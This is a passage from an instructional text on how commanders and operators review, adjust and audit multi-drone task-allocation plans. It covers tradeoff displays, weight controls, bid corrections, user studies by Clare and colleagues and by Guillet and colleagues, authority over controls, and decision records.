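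A commander who insists on the site in both cases may have another reason, such as aircraft safety. The engineer should ask about it and test it the same way. If no reason predicts the choices, the preference may come from habit or the words "first priority" on the order. The commander can still order the drones to the site for this mission, but the engineer shouldn't change the weights for later missions on that evidence alone.

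## Showing the tradeoffs to the commander

A commander who sees only the highest-scoring plan can approve or reject it, but can't tell what else the drones could do. Earlier sections compared pairs of plans to find weights and faults. The commander's screen should show a similar comparison before launch.

### What to put on the screen

Two to four plans are usually enough if they differ in which tasks get done. For each plan, the commander needs to see which tasks it leaves undone, what the team would give up to do one more task, and how far the scores would have to change before the software selected that plan. The table shows these for the two-drone river scenario with scores of 100, 30 and 10.

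| Plan | Left undone | Cost of doing more | Scores highest if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No villages | Three villages | One village costs one crossing. All three cost both crossings or the radar site | Scores stay as they are |
| Mixed | One crossing, two villages | The second crossing costs the village. The other two villages cost the crossing | The first crossing and first village are together worth more than 60 |
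| No crossings | Two crossings | One crossing costs two villages | A village is worth more than 20, or a crossing less than 15 |
| No radar | Radar site | The site costs both crossings, all three villages, or one crossing and two villages | The site is worth less than 30 |

The third column lists the tasks given up at each step, which a commander can judge without knowing any weights. The loss varies from step to step because drones do only whole tasks. Starting from the no-villages plan, adding the first village means dropping one crossing, and adding the second means dropping the other. Adding the third then requires dropping nothing, because the drone has 20 minutes left.

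The last entry for the mixed plan concerns only the first crossing and first village, which are now worth 40 together. As an earlier section showed, no choice of weights produces the mixed plan while tasks of the same kind count equally.

Listing the highest-scoring allocations doesn't help much either, because the top fourteen give the commander only two real choices. The first two are the same no-villages plan with the drones swapped. The next twelve are versions of the mixed plan that differ in the drone, crossing or village.

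A better way is to take the best plan, require at least one task from a group it leaves out, and solve again. In the river scenario, requiring one village produces the mixed plan, and requiring all three produces the no-crossings plan. The engineer can then discard any plan that is worse than another on every aim.

If the plans differ in risk or finishing time, the table needs a column for that too. For example, if visiting the radar site carries the 40% risk of drone loss from the earlier section, the commander should see that only the no-radar plan avoids it. The total scores can stay hidden at first, because a commander who sees them may simply pick the highest, which only repeats the judgement already in the weights.

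The type of chart affects how quickly people can read a plan. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015), a U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory study, compared bar charts with pie charts for showing when a plan goes off course. Both charts showed measures with different units, ranges and priorities. The 12 participants found the state and priority of each measure faster on the bar chart, and preferred it. The study did not test whether bar charts lead to better choices between plans.

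### Five ways to change the plan

A commander who dislikes the recommended plan needs a way to change it. The table shows five kinds of control, each applied to the no-villages plan.

| Control | What the person enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | A higher score for villages | No change up to 20, then the drones swap both crossings for all three villages |
| Priority checkboxes | The aims that matter now | Depends on which boxes are ticked, but never the mixed plan |
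| Plan comparison | A choice from the list | Any plan on the list |
| "What if" query | "Include one village" | The mixed plan |
| Bid correction | A bid of 31 from drone 2 for one village | The mixed plan |

Sliders let the commander adjust the weights finely, but the plan changes only at certain values. Someone who moves the village slider from 10 to 19 sees no change in the plan and may conclude that the slider doesn't work. A mark at 20 would show where the plan changes.

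Checkboxes are quicker, but they hide the weights. In a 2012 paper, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues gave each selected aim a weight of 1 and most others 0.05. Those weights would produce an odd result at the river.

**Example – Ticking every box**

The software measures each aim as the share of its tasks that the drones complete. The commander ticks the radar site and the crossings, and the plan that leaves out the villages wins with a score of 2. Then the commander decides that the villages matter too and ticks the third box.

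The plans that leave out the villages, the crossings or the radar site now tie at 2, so the software may choose the one that leaves out the radar site. Ticking nothing would also make these three plans tie, at 0.1.

A "what if" query changes the plan without changing any weights. In the system Clare and colleagues used, the operator drags an unassigned task into the plan, and the software builds a new plan around it if it can. The screen then shows the current plan, the software's proposal and the edited version side by side.

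Choosing a plan or asking for one more task affects only the mission on the screen, while changing a weight also affects every later replan. The commander should therefore use a plan comparison or a query for a one-off preference, and use the weight controls only when the priorities themselves have changed.

### An experiment with thirty operators

Clare and colleagues tested whether people benefit from changing the objective function during a mission. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed drones, a boat and an armed drone. The team had to find ten hidden, moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones when the orders allowed it. CBBA divided the tasks among the vehicles. Participants could create search tasks and accept or edit plans, but they couldn't assign a task to a particular vehicle. They had to approve every strike.

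The participants formed three groups of ten:

- The fixed group used an objective function that it couldn't change.
- The single-priority group selected one of five aims at a time.
- The combination group could select any number of the five.

The five aims were covering the area, doing the operator's search and loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, and saving fuel. Destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when it wasn't selected, so the software wouldn't plan strikes without permission.

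Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same in one and changed every five minutes in the other, starting with a search of the whole area and ending with an order to destroy all hostile targets. The table shows the main differences. Its last four rows are for the mission with changing orders.

| | Fixed | Single priority | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the objective per mission | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
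| Planning sessions with at least one change | None possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Average targets found in the first five minutes | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Operators who broke the rules of engagement | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Own confidence, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups, whether measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

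The combination group gave the highest ratings for its own performance and confidence, but was no more satisfied with the software's plans than the other groups. It answered questions about the mission more accurately than the fixed group. During the mission with changing orders, it also replied faster to two messages, which suggests that its members had attention to spare. The extra controls did not measurably increase how long operators were busy.

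The single-priority group did best when the orders had one clear aim. For the first five minutes, the top priority was covering the area, and selecting that aim made the software concentrate on it. Later orders had second and third priorities, which a single selection can't express. Members of this group changed the objective about every 42 seconds on average, compared with every 97 seconds in the combination group. Four of the ten complained in writing about being limited to one aim.

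All three violations happened in the first ten minutes, when the orders forbade destroying hostile targets. Clare and colleagues suggest that so much switching made errors more likely, but they can't rule out inexperience, poor training or a badly designed interface. The pattern could also be due to chance, since three violators would all belong to the same group about 9% of the time even if the interface made no difference.

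Whatever the cause, the design let the operator lift a ban. The weight of 0 kept strikes out of the plan only until the operator selected them as an aim, and the same operator then approved the strike. A constraint linked to the current orders would have blocked the strike regardless of what the operator selected.

The participants were students and researchers aged 18 to 38, and only one had military experience. An earlier experiment with the same system found no difference between people with and without such experience, which is somewhat reassuring. But the participants were paid $10 an hour to track dots, which is very different from commanding a real mission.

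The comparison with the fixed group is also uneven, because that group's objective couldn't change with the orders. The experiment involved about 36 statistical tests, so one or two results would probably look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the combination group's self-ratings are still significantly higher than the fixed group's, but the single-priority group's early lead in finding targets is no longer significant.

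The study leaves open whether the operators chose better weights than a designer could have set in advance. Some operators also still found the objective function opaque. One member of the combination group wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." A companion paper, *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012), also describes outdoor flights with a similar shared scheduling system, in which vehicles failed and conditions were uncertain.

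### When people use the controls for something else

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues (2007) was less favourable to adjustable weights. According to Clare and colleagues, six people used different interfaces to plan missions for several drones before launch. Some interfaces let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. Their instructions were to aim for high target value and a short mission.

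By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface without adjustable weights. But participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control. They found it intuitive to adjust the weights and trusted the results more.

Discussions afterwards showed that the participants had set their own limits on risk and considered more than value and time, which helps to explain the difference. Their plans may have scored worse only because the measures left out something they cared about. But a planner who avoids risk that the commander has accepted is giving risk too much weight. The staff would have to show the commander both plans to tell which case applies.

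Six people are too few to establish that either kind of interface is better. The work was also much slower than in the thirty-person experiment. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds, and a whole plan took up to 15 minutes. In a thesis on tools of this kind, Thomer (2007) found that displays and controls designed around trust helped people work better with the algorithm, but improved the final plans only in some cases.

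These results are a reason not to judge a display by how much its users like it. In a fairer test, operators would use each interface to make plans based on a commander's priorities, and the commander would then rank the plans without knowing which interface produced them.

### Bidding on a drone's behalf

In an auction, a person can correct a single bid without changing the weights. The CBBA extension mentioned in the first section allows this (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*). It gives every bidder a priority level, for example 0 for robots and 1 for a human operator. If two bids concern the same robot and task, the one from the higher level replaces the other. The auction then compares the robots' bids as usual.

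In one example, medical supplies must be delivered after an earthquake. A ground robot bids 10, one drone bids 8 and another bids 6, and the highest bid wins. The operator knows that the building is unstable and that a power line has fallen across the ground route. To send the drone that bid 6, the operator can raise its bid to 11. If either drone would do, the operator can multiply both drones' bids by ten, and the one that bid 8 wins with 80. The second method leaves the choice between the drones to the auction.

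**Example – A small correction and a large one**

In the river scenario, drone 1 has won the radar site and drone 2 has won both crossings. An operator wants a particular village checked and raises drone 2's bid for it from 10 to 31. Drone 2 now takes the village first and has time for only one crossing, which gives the mixed plan.

If drone 1 fails before launch, drone 2 can bid 100 for the radar site, so it goes there instead. If the operator had entered 1,000 for the village, drone 2 would still go to the village first and have no time left for the radar site.

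A correction should therefore be just large enough to win. Guillet and colleagues made their simulated operator's bids larger than any bid a robot could calculate. Their method also keeps the operator's last bid in force if the radio link fails, because the robots don't have the priority to replace it. An expiry time on each correction would limit the damage if the situation changed while the link was down.

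The method was tested in 880 simulated runs with four robots and 50 tasks. Some tasks led to a follow-up job that only certain robots could do. The simulated operator could foresee these jobs and bid for suitable robots. When it intervened on every task, delays on follow-up jobs fell by at least two-thirds.

Delays on the original tasks often increased because the nearest robot no longer always took them. Total delay still fell by 24% to 30% in three of the four task mixes. In the fourth, 39 of the 40 follow-up jobs needed the same skill, and ordinary CBBA had about 17% less total delay. The corrections had sent most of the work to one robot while the others were available. Intervening also increased the number of messages, which matters for a team with poor radio links.

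No people took part, and the simulated operator's information was always correct. The results therefore measure the value of good corrections, but a busy person will sometimes make bad ones.

Guillet and colleagues argue that the drones will still reach agreement, because the corrections change only the scores. This is plausible for a fixed correction, which can't rise as a drone takes on other tasks. But an operator who keeps correcting bids can keep reopening the auction. Each correction can also make a drone release every task it added after the corrected one, and those tasks may then go to other drones. The display should show the whole new plan before the operator confirms a correction.

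### Changing weights during a mission

A change of weights after launch can't recover the time the drones have already spent.

**Example – A change at minute 30**

The drones are flying the no-villages plan. At minute 30, drone 1 is halfway through its work at the radar site, and drone 2 has finished at one crossing. Because civilians are reportedly on the move, the commander raises each village from 10 to 40.

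Before launch, the no-crossings plan would have been the best under these scores, with a total of 220. Now the team's best option is to finish the radar site and have drone 2 check one village instead of the second crossing. This scores 170, compared with 160 for carrying on as planned. Changing the plan now gains 10 points, when it would have gained 60 before launch.

The software also needs to count the work in progress. If it still lists the radar site as a 60-minute task, it will calculate that neither drone has time for the site and send drone 1 to a village, which lowers the total to 110.

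The display should therefore compare plans from the present moment and note which started tasks each one would abandon. It should also show how long the commander has to choose. In this example, drone 2 can no longer check a village once it has fewer than 20 minutes left.

Nobody can answer a set of swing-weighting questions under time pressure, so the staff can agree on a few sets of weights before launch, such as "site first" and "villages first", and test each one with some drones missing. The commander can then switch sets with a single choice. Clare and colleagues warn that an earlier system of ready-made "plays" may be too limiting for uncertain missions, so operators still need a way to ask for something the staff didn't foresee.

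Numerical controls can also cause anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a displayed number. Suppose the village slider shows 10 and the commander would accept 25. If the commander moves it only halfway, to 17.5, the drones still skip the villages because the plan changes only above 20.

Clare and colleagues used on-off choices to avoid anchoring. The drawback is that all selected aims count equally, and the designer still sets the weights for "on" and "off". They suggest testing high, medium and low settings, or a ranking, in later work. Asking the commander to compare plans removes the starting number, but a plan marked "recommended" can have a similar anchoring effect. The software can hide that label until the commander has chosen, and vary the order of the plans.

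### Who may change what

The person at the screen often isn't the commander, so the staff should decide before launch who can use each control. One workable division is:

- The commander, or an officer the commander names, changes the weights and approves the sets prepared in advance.
- The operator chooses among plans that the commander has already accepted, asks "what if" questions and corrects bids up to an agreed limit.
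- Nobody changes a legal or safety limit through a weight control. Those changes need a new order and a new constraint.

An auction with priority levels can enforce part of this. A commander at level 2 could override an operator at level 1, and either could override the drones. Two operators at the same level need separate vehicles or tasks. Otherwise they may override each other's bids, and the auction's tie-breaking rule will decide between them.

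Every drone also has to use the same set of weights. Suppose the staff divide all the scores by 20, which leaves the priorities unchanged, but only drone 2 receives the update. Drone 1 bids 100 for the radar site while drone 2 bids 5, so drone 1 wins even if drone 2 is better placed. A version number on each set of weights lets the software detect a mismatch before it compares the bids.

### What to record

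A list of old and new weights isn't enough to reconstruct a decision. The record should also contain the reason, the plans on the screen and the effect on the drones. For the change at minute 30, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed by | The commander, at minute 30 |
| Change | Each village from 10 to 40 |
| Reason | Report of civilians on the move |
| Plans shown | Finish the site and the second crossing, or finish the site and check one village |
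| Effect | Drone 2 checks a village. One crossing stays unwatched |
| Received by | Both drones, at minute 31 |
| Ends | At the end of this mission |

The reason helps the staff decide later whether to keep the new score. If civilians were moving only that day, the village score should go back to 10. If the old score was too low all along, the staff should correct it for future missions. An end time keeps a temporary change from becoming permanent if nobody remembers to reverse it.

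The record should also include the rejected plans, because staff who later estimate weights from past choices need to know what else was possible. It should include bid corrections and "what if" queries that the commander abandoned, since a village that someone adds to the plan by hand on every mission probably has too low a score.
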